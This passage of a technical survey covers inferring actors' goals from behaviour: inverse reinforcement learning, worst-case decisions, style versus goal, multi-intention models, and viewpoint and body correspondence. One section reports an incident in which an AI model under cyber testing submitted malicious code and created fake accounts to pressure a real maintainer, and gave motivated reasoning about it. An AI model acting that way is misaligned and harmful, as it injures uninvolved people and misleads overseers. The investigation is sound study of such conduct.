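Both results show what can go wrong, but they don't show how large the errors usually are. Still, they suggest that choosing a noise model only for convenience is risky. Models of limited planning, such as Alanqary and colleagues', can avoid some of these errors, but only when the actor's mistakes are of a kind the model includes. Armstrong and Mindermann think a more promising approach is to start by assuming noisy rationality and then let the planner adapt to the actor's systematic mistakes. They cite early work that does this.

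### Planning for the worst case

An observer may not need to know the reward function, if it only has to make a decision that suits the actor. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods pick one reward from the feasible set more or less arbitrarily and then act as if it were correct. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss, over all the rewards in the set, is smallest:

choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

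Here L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the actor's true reward function. The smallest worst-case loss also measures how well the evidence suits the decision. If this loss is too high, the observer has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

Suppose the observer must choose a route for the actor in the mud example, and knows only that the extra penalty lies between 0.67 and 2. When the dry route takes 8 steps, its total penalty is 8, and the wet route's is between 5.33 and 8. The wet route is never worse, so the observer can choose it without knowing the exact extra penalty. When the dry route takes 6 steps, always choosing the wet route could lose up to 2 per trip, and always choosing the dry route could lose up to 0.67. The safest policy is to take the wet route one time in four, exactly as the actor does, which limits the average loss to 0.5. In a familiar environment,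 planning for the worst case can therefore amount to imitation, and Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation methods already work this way.

The guarantee depends on the true reward being in the set. The forgetful actor's penalty of 10 is outside the set, because that actor loses far more than 0.5 per trip. If an observer sent this actor along the wet route to spare it an 8-step walk, the actor would lose 24 instead of 8.

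The method is also less useful when the set of possible rewards is large. If the actor has never had to choose between gravel and any other surface, the set includes rewards that strongly favour gravel and others that heavily penalise it. Preparing for the worst of these can rule out sensible choices. Finding the best cautious choice may also take a lot of computation, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only the problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another.

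### Predicting an actor in a new environment

An observer that knows what an actor wants may still be unable to predict it, because the actor's choices also depend on what it believes about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an actor's behaviour reveals about what it will do after something in its environment changes. Their assumptions favour the observer. They assume that the actor always chooses what it believes is best, and that the observer can see how well each decision turns out by the actor's own standard. They also assume that the actor is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed.

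Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease whose outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often patients recover with each treatment. A hospital then wants to use the system for people who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at the same level.

Patients fall into five equally common types, and the differences between them are hidden. Two types already have this blood pressure, and the other three normally don't. The observer knows how the first two respond at this level but has never seen the other three at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit every observation but differ on how those three types would respond.

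| Types of patient who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the two types already at this level | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| With the drug, according to one model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| With the drug, according to the other model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fewest possible with the drug | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Most possible with the drug | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A system that has learned one model will choose treatment 1, and a system that has learned the other will choose treatment 0. The two systems behaved identically before the drug, so that behaviour cannot show which model a system has learned.

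The last two rows lead to the condition for ruling out a decision. The fewest possible recoveries come from assuming that none of the unseen types recover, and the most from assuming that all of them do. If z is the new blood pressure and the actor has no other information about the patient, a treatment d has

lowest recovery rate = P(recovery and z, with d)

highest recovery rate = P(recovery and z, with d) + 1 − P(z)

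The observer can rule out a treatment if and only if its highest possible rate is below another treatment's lowest possible rate. In the example, treatment 1's rate is at least 0.4, but treatment 0's could be as high as 0.8, so neither can be ruled out. If the recovery rates among patients already at this level stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of all patients were at this level. The full theorem has a longer formula for cases where the actor also has information about the individual patient.

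Bellot and colleagues then vary the assumptions:

- **More environments.** If the actor is also grounded in environments where someone has already made part of the change, the observer can use the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. More decisions can then become predictable.
- **An unspecified change.** If the actor knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever it has seen.
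- **Nearly correct beliefs.** If the actor's beliefs may be slightly wrong, the limits widen. In the medical example, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4 with exact beliefs, and by at most 0.55 if the probabilities may be off by a total of 0.1.
- **A slightly different goal.** If the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one at least 90% of the time when the patient is well, the same limit is 0.64. If the two may be unrelated, behaviour reveals nothing about the choice.

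Knowing how the environment works can narrow the limits again, for example if a measured variable explains why blood pressure and recovery tend to go together.

Some questions about intention cannot be answered from behaviour, even in the familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues consider a common definition of fairness, under which a decision about a person is fair if its expected outcome would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. They prove that any record of behaviour could have come from an actor that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so observers can never infer from the record alone that an actor meant to be unfair.

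These theorems cover every model of the world that fits the data, including very strange ones. An observer with good reason to think some models are more likely than others can predict more than the limits suggest, just as a sensible prior can favour one reward function over another. But the prediction then depends on that reason as well as the behaviour.

### Changing the facts and watching again

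When two explanations fit everything an actor has done, an observer can sometimes create a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI models when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project unrelated to the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but no real-world harm resulted.

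In its written reasoning during the test, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. One explanation is that it made a factual mistake and would have stopped if it had known they were real, but the record of the incident also fits the possibility that it would have continued anyway.

To separate them, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed the scenario from just before the attack in a simulation that couldn't affect anyone. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

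As the evidence accumulated, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. If a simple factual mistake had caused the attacks, correcting it should have made them less frequent. An explicit instruction not to attack, however, stopped the model in most replays.

The replays also cast doubt on the model's stated reasons. When the researchers asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it often gave arguments that didn't support its answer. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because all the arguments they classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

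An observer that trusted the model's account of its beliefs would probably have inferred a more innocent intention. However, the model's answers to direct questions may not reflect what it relied on while working, so the replays don't prove that it believed it was attacking a real person. The models also sometimes suspected that the replayed environment was simulated, which could have affected their behaviour.

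The researchers think the model's reasoning was probably biased towards completing the task, but say this is difficult to analyse. Their experiment changed what the model had been told about its target, but not how much it stood to gain by finishing. To test their preferred explanation, they would also have to vary the potential gain.

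## The same goal pursued in different styles

An actor with correct beliefs and an ordinary goal can still mislead an observer if it pursues that goal in an unusual way. A style is a regular difference in how agents pursue the same goal, such as route, speed, order of steps or caution. It recurs from one occasion to the next, unlike a random error, but it differs from a goal because the actor will give it up if keeping it would mean failing.

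Suppose half of the people heading for A on the grid like to walk one row up, and at (1,0) they move up with a probability of 0.8. The other half, and everyone heading for B, follow the softmax rule with β = 1 as before. For a walker heading for A whose habits the observer doesn't know,

P(up | A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.096 = 0.448

For B the figure is still 0.440. After the first move right, A had a probability of 0.62 and B 0.38, so

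P(A | right, up) = (0.448 × 0.62) / (0.448 × 0.62 + 0.440 × 0.38) = 0.62

The model without the habit gave B a probability of 0.74 after the same two moves. In that model, the move up was more than four times as likely from someone heading for B. Including the habit leaves that move with almost no value as evidence, so A's probability stays close to the 0.62 it had before the move. Even if only one in ten of those heading for A likes the upper row, B's probability is 0.62 instead of 0.74.

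The observer can recover most of the lost evidence by learning who has the habit from completed trips, which show where the walker was going. If someone has walked to A three times and moved up at (1,0) each time, those moves are nearly 600 times more likely under the habit than as three separate mistakes (0.8³ against 0.096³). When a walker with this habit next moves right and then up, the probability of A is 0.75. For a walker known not to have it, the same moves again give B a probability of 0.74.

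### What one model makes of several styles

A pooled model fits a single reward function or policy to everyone. If it can't represent the habit, it attributes the move up to the wrong goal, as the plain calculation did. If it can, it may describe an average that matches no actual walker. For example, if half the walkers always go straight to A and the other half always go along the upper row, a single reward function fitted to all their trips makes the two routes equally attractive, and so predicts that each walker is equally likely to take either route on any trip.

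In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) recorded a person overtaking another car in a racing simulator, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. They trained a policy on all the recordings by generative adversarial imitation, and it learned to pass on the right and then swing suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which scores one moment at a time. The policy could score well by matching most of the individual moments without ever matching a whole manoeuvre. Anyone who used this policy to interpret drivers would look for a purpose behind a swerve that none of them intended.

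### Sorting trips by reward

The oldest remedy is to divide the recorded trips into groups and learn a reward function for each. Since nobody has labelled the trips, the observer has to find the groups and the rewards together. *Apprenticeship learning about multiple intentions*, which Monica Babes and colleagues published in 2011, does this with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with hidden labels:

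1. Guess K reward functions and the share of trips that each accounts for.
2. For each trip, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that it belongs to each group, with the groups' shares as priors and their reward functions supplying the likelihoods.
3. Learn each reward function again by inverse reinforcement learning, weighting every trip by its probability of belonging to that group. Update the shares too.
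4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If two styles of walking to A on the grid are equally common, a trip that moves up at (1,0) has a 0.89 probability of belonging to the upper-row group, compared with 0.18 for a trip that makes any other move there. These probabilities determine how much each trip influences each reward function.

The method needs K in advance and assumes one reward function per trip. Most methods of this kind can only handle discrete states, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026). One application, which grouped students by their behaviour, described them with 17 discrete features.

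Nonparametric Bayesian methods let the data decide the number of groups. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim published one in 2012, and *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the idea with neural networks. It uses a rule named the Chinese restaurant process, after diners who tend to join the fuller tables. If n trips have already arrived, the next one has these prior probabilities:

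joins group k: nₖ / (n + α)

starts a new group: α / (n + α)

Here nₖ is the number of trips in group k, and α sets how readily new groups form. After six direct trips and three along the upper row, with α = 1, the priors are 0.6 for the direct group, 0.3 for the upper-row group and 0.1 for a new group. The observer multiplies each prior by how well that group explains the new trip. All groups share one part of the network, which computes features of the situation. Each group also has its own small part, which turns those features into rewards.

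These methods take much more computation, especially when movement is continuous. The choice of α also influences how finely they divide the data. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, defend setting the number of groups by hand because it lets researchers choose the level of detail that interests them. This is reasonable, since "straight to A" and "to A along the upper row" are one group or two depending on the question. With either kind of method, somebody still has to interpret the resulting reward functions to decide whether two groups differ in goal or only in style.

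### Hidden style codes

Li and colleagues corrected the swerving policy by giving it an additional input, a code c that stands for the style. Training works as follows:

1. The program draws a code at random and keeps it for a whole drive.
2. The policy drives, using the code as well as the camera image.
3. The discriminator compares the result with the human recordings, as before.
4. A third network, Q, tries to guess the code from the driving. The policy earns extra reward when Q succeeds.

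Without the last step, the policy could ignore the code. With it, the policy does best if each code produces a recognisably different way of driving, while the discriminator keeps all of them close to what people do. Formally, the extra reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

E[log Q(c | drive)] + H(c)

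where H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before the drive begins.

Given 80 unlabelled recordings of overtaking and two possible codes, the policy learned to pass on the left with one code and on the right with the other. The network Q then identified the side correctly for 81.9% of moments from the human recordings. A standard clustering method was right 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and a neural network classifier was right 90.8% of the time. When the task was to take a bend on the inside or the outside, Q was almost always right.

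A randomly drawn code is enough to produce varied traffic, but it may not match the style of the driver in front. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how to fix this by inferring the code from an initial stretch of that driver's behaviour and then predicting the rest. The walker's earlier trips to A served the same purpose on the grid.

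The results still depend heavily on the number of codes. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tested a successor of InfoGAIL on a simulated hopping robot with three ways of behaving. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true groups, it scored 1.00 with three codes, 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve. With too many codes, it split groups that should have stayed whole. Their own method avoids this problem by grouping recordings with similar movements before learning a reward function for each group.

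### A shared reward with personal additions

Learning a separate reward function for each group throws away what the groups have in common. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give the example of tennis players, who all want to win but have different ways of playing. Their method, MSRD, writes the reward of a player with style i as

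Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

where R₀ is the reward for the task, Sᵢ the reward for the style, and αᵢ its weight. Training penalises large differences between Rᵢ and R₀, so whatever all the players have in common tends to end up in R₀. Varied players therefore make the task easier to identify, much as observing several experts in different environments does.

The formula assumes that every player puts the task first, and the grid shows what happens when one doesn't. Suppose each step costs 1 and a walker gets a bonus b for every cell it enters on the upper row. Going from (1,0) to A along that row takes two more steps than the direct route but earns the bonus four times, so it is worthwhile if b is greater than 0.5. If b is between 0.5 and 1, the walker still goes to A, and its preference for the upper row is a style. If b is greater than 1, each step along the row earns more than it costs, so the walker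 would do best to pace back and forth forever, and walking on the row has become its goal.

MSRD needs a style label for every recording. It would also treat a habit shared by everyone as part of the task. If everyone took the upper row to A, the preference for that row would go into R₀. FLAIR, a later system from the same group, does not need labels. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that learns table tennis from a series of people. The first demonstrates a topspin stroke and the second a slice. When a third demonstrates a push, the robot first tries to reproduce it by mixing the strokes it has already learned, and trains a new one only if no mixture comes close enough.

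In a simulated test, FLAIR created only about eleven basic strategies from 100 successive demonstrations. Finding a suitable mixture of these strategies took on average 78% fewer practice episodes than training a new policy. But an algorithm generated the different styles in these simulations, and people's styles may not blend as easily.

### Goals that change along the way

An actor can also change its goal during a trip, which no grouping of whole trips can represent. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the reward function switch at any step. Their method, HIQL, adds a table of the probabilities of moving from each "intention" to every other. It uses the same expectation-maximisation loop, but assigns each step, rather than each trip, to an intention, taking into account the steps before and after it.

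They applied it to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 positions. Two groups of ten mice had each explored the maze freely for seven hours. One group was short of water, which was available at a single place in the maze. The researchers analysed 200 paths from the thirsty group and 207 from the other, and kept a fifth of each set for testing. In both groups, a model with two intentions scored best on a standard measure that penalises unnecessary complexity.

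| Group | First intention | Second intention |
|---|---|---|
| Short of water | Go straight to the water | Return to the entrance and stay |
| Not short of water | Wander through the maze | Return to the entrance |

In both groups, the first intention dominated early and the second gradually took over. The algorithm had no information about thirst, yet the rewards it inferred differed in the way the animals' needs did, which is good evidence for the method.

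Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. Using HIQL, Zhu and colleagues found three intentions, which they call "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration". During exploitation, the mouse stayed with a spout that had just worked and left one that had not, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. When disengaged, it chose at random after a failure and was correct 64% of the time. During exploration, it always tried the other spout, usually for a few trials after the water had moved, and was correct 56% of the time. A disengaged mouse may have cared less about the water, but exploration looks like another way of finding it, and so more like a style than a goal.

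*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an observer can misread an actor by ignoring what it has just done. In the maze, the thirsty mice could get water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had good reason to leave. A reward that depends only on the mouse's current position cannot capture this. The paper's method, SWIRL, lets the reward depend on the previous position too, and lets the chance of switching modes depend on where the mouse is. In the "explore" mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for arriving at the water, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. Simpler versions switched modes rapidly and labelled some episodes "water" even though the mouse never reached the water. In a simulation with known rewards, only the version with both kinds of dependence recovered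 them accurately.

Ke and colleagues also compared inferred rewards with dopamine levels in the brains of mice, using five modes fitted to the animals' behaviour in an empty arena. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.40 for two modes and between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three, which is modest support for the claim that the method finds something the animals value.

Other methods let the reward change gradually. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), for example, uses the changing weights of recurring patterns of behaviour to recover a reward that varies over time. Zhu and colleagues' method predicted the mice's behaviour better than an earlier method in which the reward changes gradually, and they conclude that animals switch abruptly. But in their simulated test, their method did better even when both used a single fixed reward, so some of its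 advantage probably comes from how it computes rewards.

In HIQL, the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the table of switching probabilities with a small recurrent network, which uses the actor's behaviour up to the current step to estimate how likely each intention is. The resulting model, PRISM, then applies Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each intention at that step, as MOSAIC did to calculate its responsibilities. The network's estimate is the prior, and the probability of the observed action under that intention's reward is the likelihood. With three intentions, PRISM gave the thirsty mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 42% for PRISM with a single reward.

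Better prediction doesn't show how many goals an actor has. PRISM's predictions kept improving up to six intentions, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried. In recordings of a robot arm under human control, using four intentions divided the movement into phases that the researchers could name: approaching or withdrawing, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the phases became too short to interpret. Even these four phases are mostly steps towards one goal, such as moving a cup.

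### Inferring subgoals

An observer that only has to coordinate with the actor may not need to separate style from goal. *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (Yu, Jiang and Lu, NeurIPS 2024) proposes inferring a state that the other agent will reach within the next few steps. In the paper's example, an agent can get from (0,0) to (2,2) by six different sequences of four moves, so predicting the sequence is much harder than predicting the destination. Agents with different policies may also share subgoals, so an observer can apply what it learned from one partner to another it has never met.

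The OMG system learns from recorded games. For each moment in a game, it looks a few steps ahead and selects one of the states that followed. In cooperative games it selects the state that is best for its agent, and in games with conflicting interests it selects the worst. A network then learns to predict the selected state from the history of the game, and the agent uses this prediction when choosing its actions.

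Yu and colleagues compared OMG with methods that predict actions. In a food-gathering game, OMG earned about the same score in fewer steps, and in a chase with two partners it scored higher. The most relevant test used three scenarios from the video game StarCraft, where the agent joined teammates whose policies it had not seen in training. Averaged over 30 different sets of teammates, the cooperative version of OMG won more often than the alternatives. Results also depended on how far ahead the agent looked. Looking one step ahead amounts to predicting the next action, while an agent looking ten steps ahead could miss important states in between.

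This is good evidence that subgoals help an agent adapt to unfamiliar partners, but weaker evidence that the agent identifies what they are trying to do. OMG chooses its training examples by how much a state matters to its own agent, whether or not the other agent was trying to reach it. By the end of training, the other agent passed through the predicted state only moderately often. Even a correct subgoal can leave the final goal uncertain. On the grid, for example, (2,1) lies on the upper-row route to A and on many of the shortest routes to B.

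### Blocking the usual route

An observer can test whether a difference is one of style or of goal by blocking the usual route and seeing what the actor does instead. Suppose the actor has moved right and then up, and now meets a wall between (1,1) and (2,1). The quickest way to A is now down and along the bottom row, and the quickest way to B is up. With β = 1, an actor makes the efficient move with probability 0.79 and the move that suits the other goal with probability 0.11. Going down therefore raises the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.92, while going up raises the probability of B from 0.38 to 0.82. These figures assume that an actor who likes the upper row chooses like any other actor at the wall. If so, one blocked step provides more evidence about the goal than the habit removed.

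However, an obstacle can also change the actor's goal. Zhu and colleagues simulated this on a grid of the same size. The actor started at (0,0) and headed for (4,4), but each time it ran into a barrier, it had a 30% chance of giving up and changing its goal to returning to the start. From 1,024 runs, their method with two reward functions correctly estimated, on average, the probability at each step that the actor had given up. The gradual method they compared it with overestimated this probability when the actor first met a barrier and underestimated it near the end.

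In Sheng and colleagues' version, the actor's frustration builds up. The chance of a change is 15% after one collision, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. PRISM can track this build-up because its network stores information about earlier collisions. The table shows the error in the value of each position under the inferred rewards, where lower is better.

| Model | Error for the original goal | Error for giving up |
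|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| The same reward solver, one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single-reward model described the original goal at least as well as the other two models, but it was the worst of the three at describing the actor after it had given up. PRISM's lead over HIQL on the original goal is within the variation between test runs, and its lead on giving up is only slightly larger than that variation. An observer who wants to know the original goal should give most weight to the actor's first response to an obstacle, since later ones may belong to a new goal. But the simulated actors changed their goals and had no distinct styles, so neither experiment shows whether these methods would mistake a habitual detour for a change of goal.

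Mone and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the goal is known and only the style varies. They trained a simulated arm to touch six targets with its fingertip, using one policy per target, and recorded 100 movements from each. Their method divided the movements into twelve groups instead of six, splitting those for each target by which way the elbow bent. The true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target, so this was purely a difference in style.

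A reward function learned from one of the twelve groups penalises the other elbow position, although the arm had no such preference. Mone and colleagues measured the error with a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores changes in the reward that cannot affect behaviour, such as its scale. The rewards for single groups were on average 0.71 from the true reward. When the researchers combined the two rewards for each target, taking the higher one in each situation, the distance fell to 0.54. The best result for the successor of InfoGAIL was 0.62, with six codes. Combining the rewards removes the false preference, but the observer has to know which two groups share a target, and grouping similar movements doesn't reveal that. Moving a target could reveal it, because the movements in both of its groups should then end in the new place, with the elbow still bent in opposite directions.

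## Changes of viewpoint, body and knowledge

An observer can compare elbow positions only if it can see the actor's elbow and has an arm of its own. Most of the methods so far also assume that the actor knows the same facts as the observer. Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The observer may see the scene from a different position, its body may need different movements for the same purpose, or the actor may know less or more than the observer.

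### A picture with the vertical axis reversed

Suppose the observer knows where A and B are, but its camera reverses up and down and it doesn't correct for this. The actor moves right and then up, but the observer records a move right and then down. Moving down leads away from both goals, but an actor heading for A is more likely to make this mistake (probability 0.096) than one heading for B (0.060). The first move also favoured A, so the observer gives A a probability of 0.72. If it had corrected the image, it would have given B a probability of 0.74.

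The mistake comes from mixing two frames of reference. If the observer had taken the goals' positions from the same reversed picture, B would have appeared at (4,−4), and the observer would have given it 0.74 as before. The risk is greatest for observers that interpret others through their own skills or values, because they learned those from their own position. MOSAIC, for example, leaves out the visual stage that would have to make the correction.

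An observer that considers the picture equally likely to be reversed or not gives B a probability of 0.62. It can tell that the actor moved right and then moved out of the bottom row, but not in which direction. This still favours B, because an actor heading for A would have had no reason to leave the row.

### Working out what the actor sees

The direct remedy is geometry. If the actor stands at position p and faces in direction θ, an object at x appears to the actor at

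R(−θ)(x − p)

where R(−θ) is a rotation by the angle −θ. Subtracting p puts the actor at the centre of the scene, and the rotation turns the scene to match its heading. Noma and colleagues' simulated footballers used a reconstruction of this kind to estimate what a teammate's camera would show. The same calculation reveals which objects a wall hides from the actor, so it also helps an observer work out what the actor knows.

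The observer needs the actor's position and heading and the location of every relevant object. A simulation provides these exactly, but a robot has to estimate them from images. If it misjudges the actor's heading by 10 degrees, it will misplace an object four metres away by about 70 centimetres, which could be enough to confuse two cups on a table.

### Features that ignore the camera

Another approach is to describe the scene in a way that stays the same when the camera moves. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, adapted generative adversarial imitation for this purpose. If the actor and the learner appear from different angles, the ordinary discriminator can tell them apart just by recognising the angle, and the learner gets no useful reward. Stadie and colleagues therefore use three networks:

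- A feature network turns each image into a list of numbers.
- A second network uses these features to judge whether the behaviour is skilled.
- A third network uses them to guess which of the two settings the image came from.

The feature network learns to help the second network and hinder the third. In effect, it minimises

error in judging skill − λ × error in guessing the setting

where λ sets how strongly it removes signs of the setting. Training needs both skilled and unskilled behaviour from the actor's side. If every skilled example came from one camera and every unskilled one from the other, removing all signs of the camera would also remove the signs of skill.

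The researchers tried this in three simulated tasks. In two of them, moving a point to a target and reaching with a jointed arm, the camera angles differed by about 40 degrees. The learner acquired reasonable policies, though not quite as good as when it saw demonstrations from its own viewpoint. A policy trained from the learner's own viewpoint failed completely when applied directly to the other one. In the point task, the final reward fell steadily as the difference in angle grew.

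Discarding information can remove something the observer needs, as it did for the observer who couldn't tell up from down. When Stadie and colleagues set λ too high, the features no longer contained enough information to recover the reward. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, the method failed when the camera angle changed, so the researchers changed only the pendulum's colour.

Two cameras filming at once can show a network which information to keep. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, recorded people pouring drinks with two smartphones, one showing the pourer's own view and the other moving freely around the scene. Their network f learns from sets of three images. Two of them, a and p, show the same moment from different cameras, while n shows a different moment from the same recording. Training aims for

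|f(a) − f(p)|² + α < |f(a) − f(n)|²

where α is a safety margin. The features must therefore ignore whatever differs between the cameras, but keep whatever changes over time, such as the tilt of the bottle.

The table shows the network's errors on new recordings. Alignment error measures how far off the network was when matching a stage of pouring to the same stage in another video, as a share of the video segment's length. Each of the other columns shows how often the network got a particular fact wrong.

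| Features | Alignment error | Is the hand touching the container? | Is there liquid in the cup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28.1% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Standard image features | 29.8% | 47.4% | 49.2% |
| Trained on one camera at a time | 25.8% | 12.6% | 31.9% |
| Trained on paired cameras | 18.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% |

Pairing the cameras clearly improved alignment and the recognition of hand contact. But it hardly helped the network detect whether the cup contained liquid, which is probably the most important fact for inferring why someone is pouring.

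The features were still good enough to teach a robot. The robot received more reward the more closely the features of its own camera images matched those of a single video of a person pouring. After 10 rounds of 10 attempts, it consistently poured beads into a cup, but it failed when it used features from the other training methods. The task tested differences in both position and body, because a robot arm had to reproduce what a human hand did. The network first needed about an hour of paired recordings, including 20 minutes of robot arms.

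The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that synchronised demonstrations from several viewpoints can be difficult to collect in complex environments. A single viewpoint, however, may hide information that no processing can recover. Klein and Singla (2023), in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, therefore let the learner choose which viewpoint to watch from and combine what it sees from each. For example, a camera at ground level might show only the actor's sideways movement on the grid, and a side view would show whether it had also moved up.

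As of mid-2025, general-purpose AI models that process images and text still had trouble connecting first-person and third-person views of an activity. *EgoExoBench* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these models on videos filmed from both views. They did well on questions about a single view, but struggled to match events across views and to follow their order in time. Newer models may do better. The benchmark tests only whether a model can connect the two views, which is easier than working out what the person in the video can see or believes.

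### Learning the view from errors in value

The Osaka group's method of recognising behaviour by rising values was meant to avoid converting between viewpoints, but the observer still has to judge how good the actor's situation is. Takahashi, Shimada and Asada (2009), in *View Estimation Based on Value System*, proposed that an observer can learn to estimate the actor's view the same way it learns values. It imitates an observed behaviour, compares the value it expected with what follows, and adjusts its estimate of the view to reduce the error. They suggest that a child may learn to interpret a caregiver's behaviour in this way, and they tested the method on simple humanoid robots.

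The grid shows why such errors contain information about the view. Suppose again that reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. An efficient step multiplies the value by 1/0.9, so the temporal-difference error, γV(s′) − V(s), is zero. The table gives this error for the actor's second move, which the observer records as a move down.

| Assumed goal | Picture taken as it is | Picture turned over |
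|---|---|---|
| A | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| B | −0.09 | 0 |

The error disappears only if the observer assumes both that the actor wants B and that the picture is upside down. An observer that already knows the actor is going to B can use the error to correct its view. An observer that also has to infer the goal can try each combination of goal and orientation.

The method depends on the actor being efficient. If the actor takes a real detour, the observer may change a view that was already correct until the detour looks like progress. Watching many trips would help, because a camera that reverses the picture does so every time, while most detours vary from trip to trip.

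### Matching one body to another

Even with a perfect view, an observer may have no movement that corresponds to the actor's. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, the problem of deciding which states and actions of one body count as equivalent to those of another. An observer could match the actor's joint angles, the path of the hand, or the effect on the object, but matching one can prevent matching another. For example, if a robot with a shorter arm exactly copies the joint angles of a person reaching for a cup, its hand will miss the cup.

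Suppose the observer on the grid can also move diagonally. It could reach B in four steps, while the actor needs eight, so the observer can't match the actor's steps one by one with its own. If the observer assumes that the actor could move diagonally too, it will treat the lack of diagonal moves as evidence against B and give B a probability of only 0.67 after the actor moves right and up. The assumption has little effect here because the actor is still getting closer to B.

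When bodies differ more, there may be no single correct match. Sermanet and colleagues also trained a robot to copy people's poses and compared its joint positions with poses that people had matched to the robot's. The error was 29.5% with all their training methods combined and 42.4% for random poses. They note that perfect imitation is impossible on this measure, because different people imitate the same robot pose differently. In their video, the robot lowers its torso when a person crouches, which is a sensible match for a robot without legs.

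The observer also has to match parts of the actor's body to parts of its own. The Osaka group's earlier work on imitation assumed that the observer could already recognise the actor's body parts, but Tamura and colleagues drop that assumption. Their observer divides the image of the actor's body into regions, assigns each region to a part of its own body, and adjusts the division using the temporal-difference error. A robot with a wheeled base and one arm might, for example, treat a thrower's legs and trunk as one part that corresponds to its base. The researchers tested the method on a throwing motion, using a human and a robot that balances like an inverted pendulum. The method has the same weakness as learning the view, because a division can make the movement look like progress and still be wrong.

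### Rewards from videos of different bodies

An observer can avoid matching movements if it can recognise progress on the task. Asked to put five pens into a cup, a person would probably scoop them all up at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one by one. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, use this example to motivate a method that learns a measure of progress from videos of different bodies doing the same task. A network φ turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and training works as follows:

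1. Choose a frame from one video, such as the moment when half the pens are in the cup.
2. Find the most similar frames in a video of another body, and average their features.
3. Look for the closest match to this average back in the first video.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the distance in time between the frame it started from and the frame it returns to.

The network does well if it represents stages that occur in every video, however long each body takes to reach them. Nobody has to label the stages or the bodies. The reward for a new situation s is then

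r(s) = −|φ(s) − g|² / κ

where g is the average of the features of all the final frames, and κ sets the scale. The reward rises as the situation comes to resemble a finished task.

Zakka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated sweeping task in which an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. The agent had one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round body with two gripping arms. The long stick could sweep all the blocks at once, and the gripper's demonstrations were on average 2.3 times as long. In each test, the researchers learned a reward from demonstrations by three of the bodies and used it to train the fourth. The fourth body learned faster with this reward than with any other learned reward they tried, and in some cases faster than with the true reward, which depends only on the number of blocks in the zone. Videos of real people also helped a simulated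 robot arm learn to push an object.

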